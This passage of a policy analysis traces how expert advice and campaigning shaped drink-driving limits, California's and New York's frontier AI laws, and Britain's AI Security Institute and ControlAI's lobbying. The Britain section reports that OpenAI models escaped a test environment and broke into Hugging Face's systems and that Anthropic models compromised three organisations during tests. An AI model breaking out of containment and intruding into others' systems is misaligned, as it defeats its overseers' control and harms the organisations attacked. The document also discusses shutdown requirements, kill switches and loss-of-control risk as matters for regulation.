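Some opponents in Washington State doubted that a lower limit would make the roads safer. The lead Republican on the Senate's transportation committee said that more state troopers and drink-driving patrols would do more. Senators also worried about harm to bars, restaurants and wineries, and progressive Democrats feared that police would stop more people in heavily policed neighbourhoods. Utah's experience somewhat eases the concerns about trade and arrests, but Utah differs from Washington in how much people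 drink and where they live. The public was easier to convince. In a poll described by HeraldNet's *State's drunk driving limit will not be lowered this year* (2026), support for the lower limit rose from 54% to 71% after people read about its likely benefits.

A more basic reason, suggested by the history of the 0.08% limit, is that Congress has not threatened to withhold money from states without a 0.05% limit. The Board therefore has to persuade each state legislature separately, whereas for train control it had to persuade only Congress. Utah was also the first state to adopt the 0.08% limit, in 1983, and Dinh-Zarr cited it as a precedent. But good results did not lead every state to adopt the limit. In 2000 Congress decided to withhold highway construction money from any state that had not adopted 0.08% by 2004, and all 50 had it by then.

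### Events and the proposals that fit them

Drink-driving kills over 10,000 people a year, far more than train collisions, but only a few at a time, and the worst cases tend to suggest remedies other than a lower alcohol limit. In May 2025 a suspected repeat drunk driver killed Braun Levi, an 18-year-old tennis player, in Manhattan Beach, California. His death and a series of news reports on repeat offenders drew wide attention. Streetsblog California's *Newsom Signs Bi-Partisan Package of New DUI Laws* (2026) reports that the governor signed four bills in September 2026, introducing longer licence bans and heavier penalties for repeat offenders. None of the main provisions lowered the limit, although the Board had testified in California on impaired driving the year before.

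That was a reasonable response to the case, because a driver who ignores the 0.08% limit is a better argument for tougher penalties than for a lower limit. Most drink-driving deaths also involve drivers at or over the existing limit. Of the 936 people who died in Washington state crashes involving a drinking driver between 2020 and 2024, only 156, or one in six, died in crashes where the impaired driver was below 0.08%. Supporters answer that a lower limit deters heavy drinkers too, and Li and colleagues found some evidence of this in Utah. But that effect can be seen only across thousands of drivers, so no single death can demonstrate it. At Chatsworth, by contrast, the Board's investigator knew the morning after the crash that train control would have prevented it.

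Keeping a proposal ready therefore seems to help most when an accident happens that the proposal would clearly have prevented, and when much of the legislature already supports it. Utah shows that a proposal can also succeed without an accident if a legislator is looking for a proposal and has the votes. Two campaigns are too few to show how often waiting proposals succeed, and the Board's 197 open recommendations with unacceptable responses suggest that many wait a long time.

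A deadlier disaster does not guarantee legislation either. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people, more than twice as many as at Chatsworth. The transport secretary acted immediately on the Board's first urgent recommendations. The Board issued 50 recommendations in its final report a year later, and Congress took up many of them. But in the summer of 2026 the Board complained that legislators had left for their August recess without agreeing on a final bill.

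## Frontier AI laws in California and New York

California passed its law on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, without a prior accident like the Chatsworth crash. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed one bill on 29 September 2024, asked a group of experts for advice, and signed a weaker bill exactly a year later. Most of the second bill's main provisions had already appeared in the vetoed bill or in promises that companies had made, though some of its text comes from the experts, and its supporters said it carried out the experts' recommendations. The experts probably had more influence on Newsom's decision to sign than on the bill's contents.

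### The bill Newsom vetoed

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, authored Senate Bill 1047. Safety campaigners sponsored it, which in California means they promoted it from outside the legislature. According to *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), a press release from the three sponsors (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action), supporters included more than 70 academic researchers, over 120 employees of frontier AI companies and several unions. The AI company Anthropic thought the bill was good on balance.

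The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training such a model and be able to shut it down. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. According to LegiPlex's copy of the bill, they would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the attorney general could have held developers liable if models they controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The bill would also have created a state board to oversee frontier models and required companies that rent out large computing clusters to check on their customers.

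Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time (*Toward a Federal Framework*). According to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, it became Silicon Valley lobbyists' main target and alarmed prominent Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, said it would have stifled innovation.

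The legislature passed the bill anyway, but Newsom vetoed it. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly that the bill selected models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He also wanted rules based on evidence about where AI was heading. He did not mention liability, audits or the shutdown requirement.

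Wiener replied that leading AI researchers had helped write the bill and that it was "patently absurd" to suggest it lacked an empirical basis. He added that he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while he could still change the text.

### The working group's report

Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, to lead the new group. Li had lobbied against SB 1047, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. But Yoshua Bengio, one of the bill's best-known supporters, was among the outside experts who reviewed the group's draft in March 2025, so the final report drew on both sides of the debate over the bill.

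Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) set out eight principles in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* but endorsed no bill. They reasoned that legislators who act before the evidence is clear may pass rules that prove useless, while those who wait may be too late to prevent harm. They therefore favoured policies that produce evidence, such as requiring companies to publish their safety practices and report incidents. They also wanted outsiders to check companies' claims, partly because tobacco companies had suppressed independent research on their products.

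They also argued that the evidence had changed since the veto. For example, OpenAI had reported in April 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. The experts relied mainly on tests, historical comparisons and the companies' own warnings. They had no disaster to explain, unlike the Transportation Safety Board after a crash.

MultiState, which tracks state legislation, was surprised by how closely the draft report's principles matched the final version of SB 1047. The experts may have taken some of their ideas from the bill, which makes their own influence harder to isolate. The match also suggests that the bill's campaigners had some influence despite the veto. Newsom convened the group to follow up his veto, so without SB 1047 he might never have convened it. He acknowledged in his veto message that the bill had "magnified the conversation"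 about AI's threats.

### What SB 53 kept and dropped

The Senate passed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, by 37 votes to none in May 2025, before he added most of its safety provisions. He announced the main amendments on 9 July, three weeks after the group's final report. Encode AI (2025), formerly Encode Justice and again a sponsor, said the amendments would turn the group's recommendations into law. The act took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

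The table compares the two bills with the report. Its main sources are CSIS, the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the summaries that the California Legislature (2025) and the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) prepared for members.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Working group's report (June 2025) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | Source of SB 53's version |
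|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Developers could be liable for harm or imminent threats from models they controlled | No principle on liability | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but no new liability for the harm itself | Weaker than SB 1047; not from the report |
| Safety frameworks | Safety plan before training, reasonable safeguards, and no release of unreasonably risky models | Developers should disclose risks, safety practices and test results | Large developers must publish and follow a framework on ten topics, but the law sets no safety standard | SB 1047 and company practice; the report supports publication |
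| Incident reporting | Within 72 hours | Compulsory for developers, voluntary for users, with a narrow list of harms at first | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury; the public may report too | SB 1047 for the duty; the report for combining it with public reports |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees and contractors | Protection, possibly including reports of dangerous but legal conduct | Protection for certain employees who report catastrophic risks or violations | SB 1047 and the report |
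| Audits | Independent audit every year | Third-party assessment is "essential" | None required; large developers disclose how far outside evaluators took part | Weaker than SB 1047 and the report |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Caution about company-size thresholds and about using computing power alone | Over 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | SB 1047 for computing power; the revenue test goes against the report's general advice |

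SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

Lawmakers removed the shutdown requirement in stages. An Assembly draft of 2 September 2025 only required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down, and the enacted law's list of required disclosures does not include this.

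### How much text came from the experts

The best evidence that the experts shaped SB 53 is a fairly minor clause requiring the Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes. The department must consider how early a developer can tell whether the law applies, how hard this is to work out, and whether outsiders can check it. The report by Bommasani and colleagues had listed the same three considerations in the same order, so the legislature almost certainly took them from there.

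The incident reporting rules are also close to the experts' design. SB 1047 would already have required developers to report incidents, but the report explains why mandatory reporting by developers should run alongside voluntary reporting by users. SB 53 combines the two and initially covers only four kinds of incident.

The law's opening findings also repeat several of the report's principles almost word for word, but these similarities matter less because findings impose no duties on anyone. Counting them as influence would have the same problem as counting research language in congressional bills.

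The sponsors told legislators that SB 53 implemented four key recommendations from the report: published safety practices, published test results, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The bill does match those recommendations, but the sponsors had good reason to credit the report with as much as possible, because they needed the signature of the governor who had commissioned it. Safety plans, incident reporting and whistleblower protection had all been in SB 1047 already.

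The experts had less success with their more demanding advice. They thought developers could not adequately assess their own models. They also favoured a legal safe harbour for independent researchers, whom companies' terms of service often bar from safety testing. SB 53 does not include one. According to CSIS, legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation in July 2025 but removed it from the final text.

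They also made the law harder to update as AI develops. Earlier drafts let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation. Under the enacted law, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes for the legislature to consider. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, so nobody yet knows whether legislators will act on them.

### Political cover for a weaker law

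Newsom's objections to SB 1047 apply almost as much to SB 53, which he signed. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and its revenue test puts the heaviest duties on an even smaller group of large companies. It takes no more account of where people use a model than SB 1047 did. The biggest changes were to liability, audits and shutdown, which Newsom had not criticised in his veto message. This suggests that his stated reasons for the veto were incomplete and that the report helped him accept a milder bill without appearing to back down.

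A defender of Newsom could answer that a crude threshold does less damage in a law that mainly requires disclosure, because the developer of a harmless model that meets the threshold has some extra paperwork but can still release the model. This argument is reasonable, but Newsom gave a different one in his veto message, where he warned that focusing on large models could give the public a false sense of security.

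Legislators also used the experts' authority to support a choice the experts had advised against, an example of what Weiss described as using research to justify a decision. The California Legislature's analysis of the September draft lists the $500 million revenue test among several "additional recommendations" from the working group. Bommasani and colleagues had cautioned against general thresholds based on company size, because a small company can build a powerful model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown. They allowed that a revenue threshold might suit a law meant to protect start-ups, but calling the revenue test a recommendation of the report overstates what they wrote.

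But the report would have been an odd choice if Newsom had wanted only political cover. Its recommendations went further than what he signed in 2025, and campaigners could quote it as an official document when they asked for the remaining measures.

Experts can also influence a law by giving a politician political cover to sign it. The legislature had already passed a stronger bill, so Governor Newsom was the main obstacle. If he would have vetoed SB 53 without the report, the experts changed the law even though they supplied little of its text. KQED reported that at the signing, Wiener thanked Newsom for convening the group and for "working with us to refine the legislation", which is consistent with the report having helped them reach a deal. But the milder bill, a year of AI progress and Anthropic's endorsement might have been enough to persuade Newsom, and no document shows what he would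 have done without the report.

### What companies already did

A third explanation is that SB 53 passed because it required little that large companies were not already doing. According to the law's findings, major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry best practice. Twenty AI companies had made similar commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The sponsors assured legislators that the bill's requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". A developer can meet the transparency report requirement by including the information in the document it usually publishes with a new model.

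Company positions mostly support this explanation. Anthropic cautiously supported SB 1047 and later became the first major developer to endorse SB 53, which Meta called a positive step. CSIS also found that, across states, the strictest frontier AI bills failed, while modest ones that resembled industry practice became law.

Trade associations still opposed SB 53, which is harder to explain if the bill placed no burden on companies. The Chamber of Progress, which represents technology companies, called the bill's definition of catastrophic risk vague and said the safety planning would be impractical. It may have been speaking for companies with less developed safety programmes than Anthropic's, or trying to prevent stricter laws later.

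Company practice was also patchier than the findings imply. In a 2024 index cited in the working group's report, 14 major developers scored an average of 31% for openness about how they reduced risks. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that supported SB 53, found in 2025 that only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. Publishing a full framework would have been a real change for some developers.

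SB 53 also makes voluntary promises enforceable. A large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million. This is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be covered, so bad publicity might matter more. The penalty could also encourage a company to promise less. The company chooses most of what its framework says, and can weaken it later if it publishes its reasons within 30 days.

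Some duties go beyond the usual voluntary commitments. Large developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, and all frontier developers must report serious incidents.

The provisions on which expert advice and company practice differed are the most useful for comparing these explanations. Experts wanted outside audits, but the industry resisted making them compulsory, and legislators did not require them. Legislators did require incident reporting, which experts wanted and companies' voluntary commitments did not consistently include. This pattern suggests that companies' resistance limited how strict the law could be and that experts had some influence within those limits. However, it rests on very few provisions, and the published drafts do not show who asked for each change.

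### The 2026 laws on auditors

California returned to the subject of audits on 9 September 2026, when Newsom signed Senate Bill 813 and Assembly Bill 1405. The laws regulate AI auditors but do not require anyone to hire them. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register from 2029, keep records for ten years and avoid conflicts of interest. For instance, an auditor cannot staff an audit with anyone who was responsible for the audited work at the company within the past 12 months.

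SB 813 lets auditors with proven expertise apply for a further, voluntary status as independent verification organisations. A company has some reason to hire one because the audit will count as relevant but not conclusive evidence if someone later sues over harm from the company's model.

Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, says in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that the bill codifies one of the working group's primary recommendations. This is partly true. The experts wanted independent assessment, but they distinguished it from work by contractors with commercial ties to a developer. An auditor that a company chooses and pays would have such ties, even with conflict-of-interest rules. The safe harbour for unpaid researchers would have been closer to what the experts had in mind.

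CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes AB 1405's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, saying that industry cannot be left to "grade its own homework". But the audits are voluntary, so a company can still rely on its own assessment.

The industry was divided. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the Business Software Alliance opposed both bills because national and international standards were still developing. MLex (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported them. In July, both companies had also backed an Illinois law, the first in any state to require audits of large frontier developers. They argued that more capable AI needed new standards, and they may also have hoped that Congress would adopt a similar national rule.

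Company practice in 2025 therefore can't explain everything that became law in 2026. By then, two of the companies most affected had accepted a compulsory check that legislators had been unable to include in SB 53 a year earlier. The working group had kept the idea credible in the meantime, but AI had also become much more capable, and either could explain the change.

On 18 September, Newsom ordered the state to bring its registry of auditors forward to 2027 and to consult national experts on stronger measures. He asked for recommendations by 16 November on placing auditors inside frontier AI companies, having them verify companies' safety frameworks, and creating a "kill switch" that the government could verify. The kill switch resembles the shutdown requirement in SB 1047, which he vetoed in 2024, so the campaigners would regain part of what they lost if California adopted it.

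### New York's RAISE Act

New York passed a similar law without an equivalent of Newsom's working group. Assembly Member Alex Bores and a co-sponsor developed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which passed in June 2025, the same month the final California report came out. Bommasani and colleagues mention New York's bill as one that would make companies publish safety protocols. New York legislators did not need the finished report to think of this requirement, and California legislators might have thought of it without the report too.

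Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and a later amendment, known in New York as a chapter amendment, completed it. CSIS compares the versions:

| Subject | Earlier version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train, plus some cheaper models that copy larger ones | Over 10²⁶ operations, from developers with revenue above $500 million |
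| Catastrophe | At least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control over AI | Not included | Included |
| Audits | Required | Companies disclose whether they used outside evaluators |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | No provision |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

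The New York bill had lost its provisions on audits and whistleblower protection by the time Hochul signed it. An amendment after signature added loss of control, which broadened the harms the law covered. The final law was also closer to SB 53 on several points than the first version had been, so New York may have adopted some of the California experts' ideas indirectly.

Whistleblower protections stayed in California's bill, where the governor's own experts had recommended them, but were dropped from New York's. Their report may have helped keep the protections in California's bill. But New York employment law already protects many private-sector whistleblowers, so legislators there had less need for them.

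CSIS attributes the removal of audits to fierce opposition. In Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy*, Bores says he and his co-sponsor dropped the section because it had become too weak, and because legislators in other states feared that lobbyists would present it as the most any state should require. The two accounts are compatible, since opposition had presumably weakened the section. A politician might prefer to describe a defeat as a strategy, but Illinois did pass a stronger requirement the following year.

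### What predicts AI laws across states

Research covering every state could show whether California and New York are typical. In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) found 181 AI bills from 2018 to 2022, 27 of which became law, and tested which state characteristics predicted adoption in a given year.

States were less likely to adopt AI laws when unemployment was high. Parinandi and colleagues think legislators feared appearing to promote a technology that voters associated with losing jobs. States with large economies, and states where Democrats controlled the whole government, were somewhat more likely to adopt AI laws, though the evidence for both was weak. A state's average political ideology made no measurable difference to adoption. But in votes on individual bills, Democrats and liberals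 were more likely to support consumer protection.

These results are fragile because the researchers used about 15 variables to explain at most 27 laws. A common rule of thumb calls for at least ten events per variable, or about 150 laws. They also found that high inflation predicted fewer laws, but they used the national inflation rate, which is the same for every state in a given year. The study covers only a few years, so anything else that changed nationally over that period could explain the result.

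The study had no variable for expert advice, campaigning or lobbying, so it can't show whether safety bodies made any difference. It also ended before states began to regulate frontier AI. Many of the bills it covered set up study committees or promoted economic development, which are much easier to support than duties on powerful companies.

Parinandi and colleagues found no sign that states copied their neighbours or states with similar politics. There were so few laws that they could easily have missed a moderate effect. Legislators may also now share ideas in ways that comparing neighbouring states would not reveal.

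Bores founded "Frontier AI Legislators", a private group on the messaging app Signal. According to Axios, its nine members are Democrats from seven states who exchange bill language and compare what lobbyists tell them. Bores said lobbyists were going from state to state and sometimes telling legislators different things. Wiener and Bauer-Kahan are also members, so the group includes authors of SB 53, the RAISE Act and California's auditor registry law.

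Monique Priestley, a Vermont member, said the group made her less intimidated about working on bills that would attract intense lobbying, because often only one or two people in a state legislature lead on AI. A trusted colleague who has already passed a similar bill can tell her which objections to expect. Hall and Deardorff think lobbyists give their allies similar help, but here it comes from other legislators.

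The resulting laws and bills in California, New York, Illinois and Massachusetts all count more than 50 deaths as a catastrophe and include loss of control among the risks. Campaigners and academics also often work in several places. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, was also vice-chair of a group working on the European Union's code of practice for AI.

This copying makes it harder to count a safety body's successes. If experts persuade one legislator to include a clause and three other states copy it, they have influenced four laws, but these are not four independent tests of whether their advice persuades people. A bad compromise can spread just as easily, and Bores's colleagues worried that New York's audit section would. The group has no Republican members, so its drafts may also be harder to pass in Republican-controlled legislatures.

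## Britain: the AI Security Institute, campaign briefings and the promised AI bill

Britain has had a government body that tests frontier AI models since 2023, but no law like California's or New York's. The Labour government promised one in July 2024. Since then, the AI Security Institute has told ministers how dangerous the models are becoming, and a campaign group called ControlAI has persuaded more than 125 parliamentarians to ask for binding rules, but the promised bill has not appeared. In October 2026, after AI agents had broken into several organisations' systems, the government proposed some new powers in a cyber security bill, and people disagree about how broad those powers are.

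### A testing body without legal powers

The AI Security Institute began as the AI Safety Institute. Its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, presented AI as both unpredictable and a chance to improve growth and public services. The institute now describes itself as a research organisation that tests leading models before their release, works with companies to make them safer and informs policymakers in Britain and allied countries. It has more than £15 million for research grants.

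Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the name change in February 2025. Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, that "security" better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. The institute kept studying more speculative risks too. *AI Security Institute*, a written answer that October by Lloyd of Effra (2025), still listed autonomous systems among its research subjects.

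Unlike the Climate Change Committee, the institute has no statutory basis, and it cannot make a company hand over a model. In 2026 the Trump administration blocked foreign testing bodies from examining American frontier models. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the British institute had resumed testing by 12 October, including on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A British law could not have overridden the American block, but it could in principle have made testing a condition of selling a model in Britain.

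*House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reported in July that the new prime minister had disbanded the institute's parent department too. The institute survived, but it depends more on ministers' goodwill than the Climate Change Committee does, because abolishing the Committee would take an Act of Parliament.

### What became of the promise

In the King's Speech of July 2024, which sets out a government's planned laws, Labour said it would seek to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". People expected a draft bill by the end of that year and later a consultation. Neither had appeared by spring 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech* (2026).

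Ministers' answers to Parliament changed between March and July 2025. In March, an MP asked about giving the institute regulatory powers, and the minister replied that the government was "clear in its ambition to bring forward legislation" on the most powerful systems (Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*). Asked a similar question in July, she said that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, and did not mention a bill (Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*). She had not withdrawn the promise, since "most" systems need not include the most powerful ones.

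Under this approach, a medicines regulator might oversee an AI tool that helps doctors, and a financial regulator might oversee one that approves loans. This suits specialised products better than general-purpose models, which have thousands of uses and whose developers are mostly abroad. In *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, the Tony Blair Institute sees merit in regulating by sector but warns that many regulators lack the money, powers and technical expertise to do it.

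The government gave its fullest recent explanation of its approach to regulating AI in the House of Lords on 16 July 2026 (transcript published as Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The minister said that AI in drug discovery and AI in classrooms raise different issues, so rules should fit the context. She said the government would legislate where it saw a need, as it had with the Online Safety Act, and was preparing a bill to make regulation more favourable to growth. She also said the government relied on the AI Security Institute's advice.

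That summer OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Anthropic then found that its own models had compromised three organisations during tests. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would "legislate wherever necessary". In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, said Narayan's plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers.

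A week later the government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security duties for essential services and their suppliers. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment aims to find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, and that regulations and a consultation will follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the amendment much more broadly. Smith argues that if a British energy company used an American model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, and ministers could inspect the developer, demand tests and punish a refusal.

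Smith dislikes the clause and has reason to stress its breadth, but the two descriptions are compatible, because a wide power can have a modest official purpose. Even on Smith's reading, the clause would cover less than Labour promised in 2024. It works through the security of essential services, so it would probably not apply to a model whose main danger was helping someone make a biological weapon.

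### How the institute's work reaches legislators

The institute probably influences Parliament mostly through ministers, who receive its advice and decide what to propose. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's Mythos model and judged it "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before. Liz Kendall, a cabinet minister, quoted this in an open letter to business leaders. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* reports that she asked companies to improve their defences and pointed to the cyber bill as part of the government's response. The published test thus helped make the case for the bill, but the government had already drafted it, and its duties fell mainly on potential victims of attacks.

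In the Lords debate, the minister instead used the institute's existence as a reason to wait before regulating. A peer said the institute did useful research but could not compel companies to cooperate, and asked when regulation would come. The minister cited the institute's advice in reply, and did so again when another peer asked whether an AI bill would be clearer for everyone. She did not mention any particular finding. In the Commons that May, Narayan had also named the institute first among the steps the government was taking to ensure responsible AI (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*).

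These few exchanges may not be typical. Checking would require a full count of the institute's mentions in Parliament, like the one Averchenkova and colleagues made for the Climate Change Committee. The count would also have to separate mentions of the institute's findings from mentions of the institute itself, because legislators could have learned something new about AI only from the findings.

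Expert assessments also reach Parliament indirectly. At the conference where he renamed the institute, Kyle cited the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio, and said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". The campaign group ControlAI then quoted him to parliamentarians. This sequence is a fairly clear case of agenda-setting. Kyle left the technology department that September without publishing a bill.

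### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI powerful enough to escape or overpower human control. Its staff in Britain ask for meetings, explain the issue and request a public act of support, much as the veterans' advocate did in Camp and colleagues' experiment.

In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, the group's policy adviser, García Martínez (2025), describes meetings between late 2024 and May 2025 with members of the Commons, the Lords and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She estimates that 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of ChatGPT. One aide thought it was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous. These are a campaigner's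 impressions, not survey results, but they fit what researchers have found in American legislatures.

García Martínez found that her own authority did little to persuade parliamentarians. She therefore began with a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and showed them the Nobel laureates and AI company chiefs who had signed it. She also used polls, press cuttings and comparisons with bridges and new medicines, which must meet safety standards before use.

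At the end she asked parliamentarians to support ControlAI's own statement, which cites the extinction warning, says superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and asks the government to deliver the binding regulation it promised. One in three of those she met signed, although aides had predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

The later totals come from *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2026), *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza, 2026) and Fortune (2026).

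| Date | Meetings so far | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Over 70 parliamentarians briefed | 1 in 3 of those briefed |
| February 2026 | 140 introductory briefings | Over 100 |
| 5 May 2026 | Over 160 meetings | 125 |
| 30 July 2026 | Not given | More than 125 |

About three advisers did this work, starting without contacts in Parliament. García Martínez writes that recruitment sped up after the first 40 or 50 supporters, because they introduced colleagues and made signing feel less risky. The published totals don't clearly show this. ControlAI seems to have passed 100 supporters in December 2025, after about a year, or roughly eight a month. The next 25 or so took five months. Introductions may well have made recruitment easier, but the most receptive parliamentarians had probably signed by then.

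### Why supporters do not measure influence

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and finds it among the fastest recruiters. The post's two writers disclose that they belong to a group that works with ControlAI and was founded by some of ControlAI's staff. The comparison is still useful. Zero Hour, which campaigns on the much more familiar cause of climate change, took five and a half years to recruit 246 parliamentarians, about half ControlAI's rate.

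A campaign can recruit supporters quickly without changing the law. Of the eight campaigns, lgonza credits only Friends of the Earth's Big Ask with legislation. It won the signatures of 412 MPs before the *Climate Change Act 2008* was passed, but it also had some 200,000 people writing to their MPs, a coalition of over 100 organisations, and a public that already broadly accepted climate change. The MPs' signatures may have reflected that support as much as they caused the Act.

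ControlAI's tally has no comparison group, so it does not show how many parliamentarians changed their minds because of the briefings. Those who accept a 45-minute meeting on AI are likely to be more concerned about it than those who decline, and García Martínez at first looked for parliamentarians interested in the subject. One listed supporter, Viscount Camrose, is a former AI minister who presumably knew about frontier AI already. Labour MPs who signed were also asking the government to keep a promise from their own manifesto.

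Some supporters signed without a meeting. According to lgonza, about 48.5% of politicians who were not already supporters signed after meeting the campaign. If that rate applied to all 160 meetings, it would account for about 78 signatures, leaving 47 from politicians who had no meeting. Emails from constituents explain perhaps five to ten of these. Many of the rest could have come through colleagues who had already signed, in which case the briefings had more effect than the meeting figures suggest. But some of these politicians may already have been worried about AI and welcomed a statement to sign.

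ControlAI could run a better test by inviting a random half of a list of parliamentarians to briefings first and the other half six months later. Counting signatures would still mislead, because hardly anyone signs a statement they haven't seen. Speeches, written questions and votes would be better outcomes to measure, since a parliamentarian can do all of those without ControlAI's help.

Even a real change of mind among legislators may not affect the law. About a quarter of the 125 supporters sit in devolved legislatures and cannot vote on a bill at Westminster. The rest are split almost equally between the two houses, so about 7% of MPs had signed. A British government with a majority largely decides which bills get parliamentary time, and ControlAI had far less access to ministers than the AI industry did. lgonza counted 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters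 from late 2024 to the end of 2025, against about one for ControlAI. Ministers meet companies as part of their job, and the count doesn't show what anyone agreed to.

Ministers became less committed to a bill as support for the campaign grew, but blaming the campaign for this because of the timing would be as unfair as crediting it with the October amendment. García Martínez herself names visible harms, such as sexualised deepfakes, and the speed of AI progress as other causes of parliamentary interest.

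### From signatures to draft clauses

ControlAI's work is most visible in proposed legal text. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a supporter, tabled a cyber bill amendment that he had drafted with ControlAI's input. The text, which appears in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), would have let ministers take powers to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency, required data centres to practise for this, and made ministers report every six months on threats including "superintelligent AI". According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, 11 MPs backed the amendment but the government did not.

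In September Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), ControlAI drafted it. The bill defines a superintelligent system as one that can neutralise or get around the human authorities responsible for national security, and would also restrict "precursors", the resources needed to build one. Its second reading was due on 13 November. The bill had no government backing, and according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, bills from individual members very rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time.

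This resembles the help for allies that Hall and Deardorff describe. Sobel might have raised the issue without ControlAI, but an MP with a few staff would have struggled to draft a ban on a technology that has no agreed definition. Here ControlAI very probably affected what Parliament was asked to consider.

The shutdown amendment was also ready four months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, much as train control was ready before the Chatsworth crash. But the government rejected a kill switch and turned to investigating incidents. The amendment fit the event less well than train control had fit Chatsworth, because a British minister could not have switched off an American company's models if, as seems likely, they were running abroad.

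### Does voluntary testing help or delay a law?

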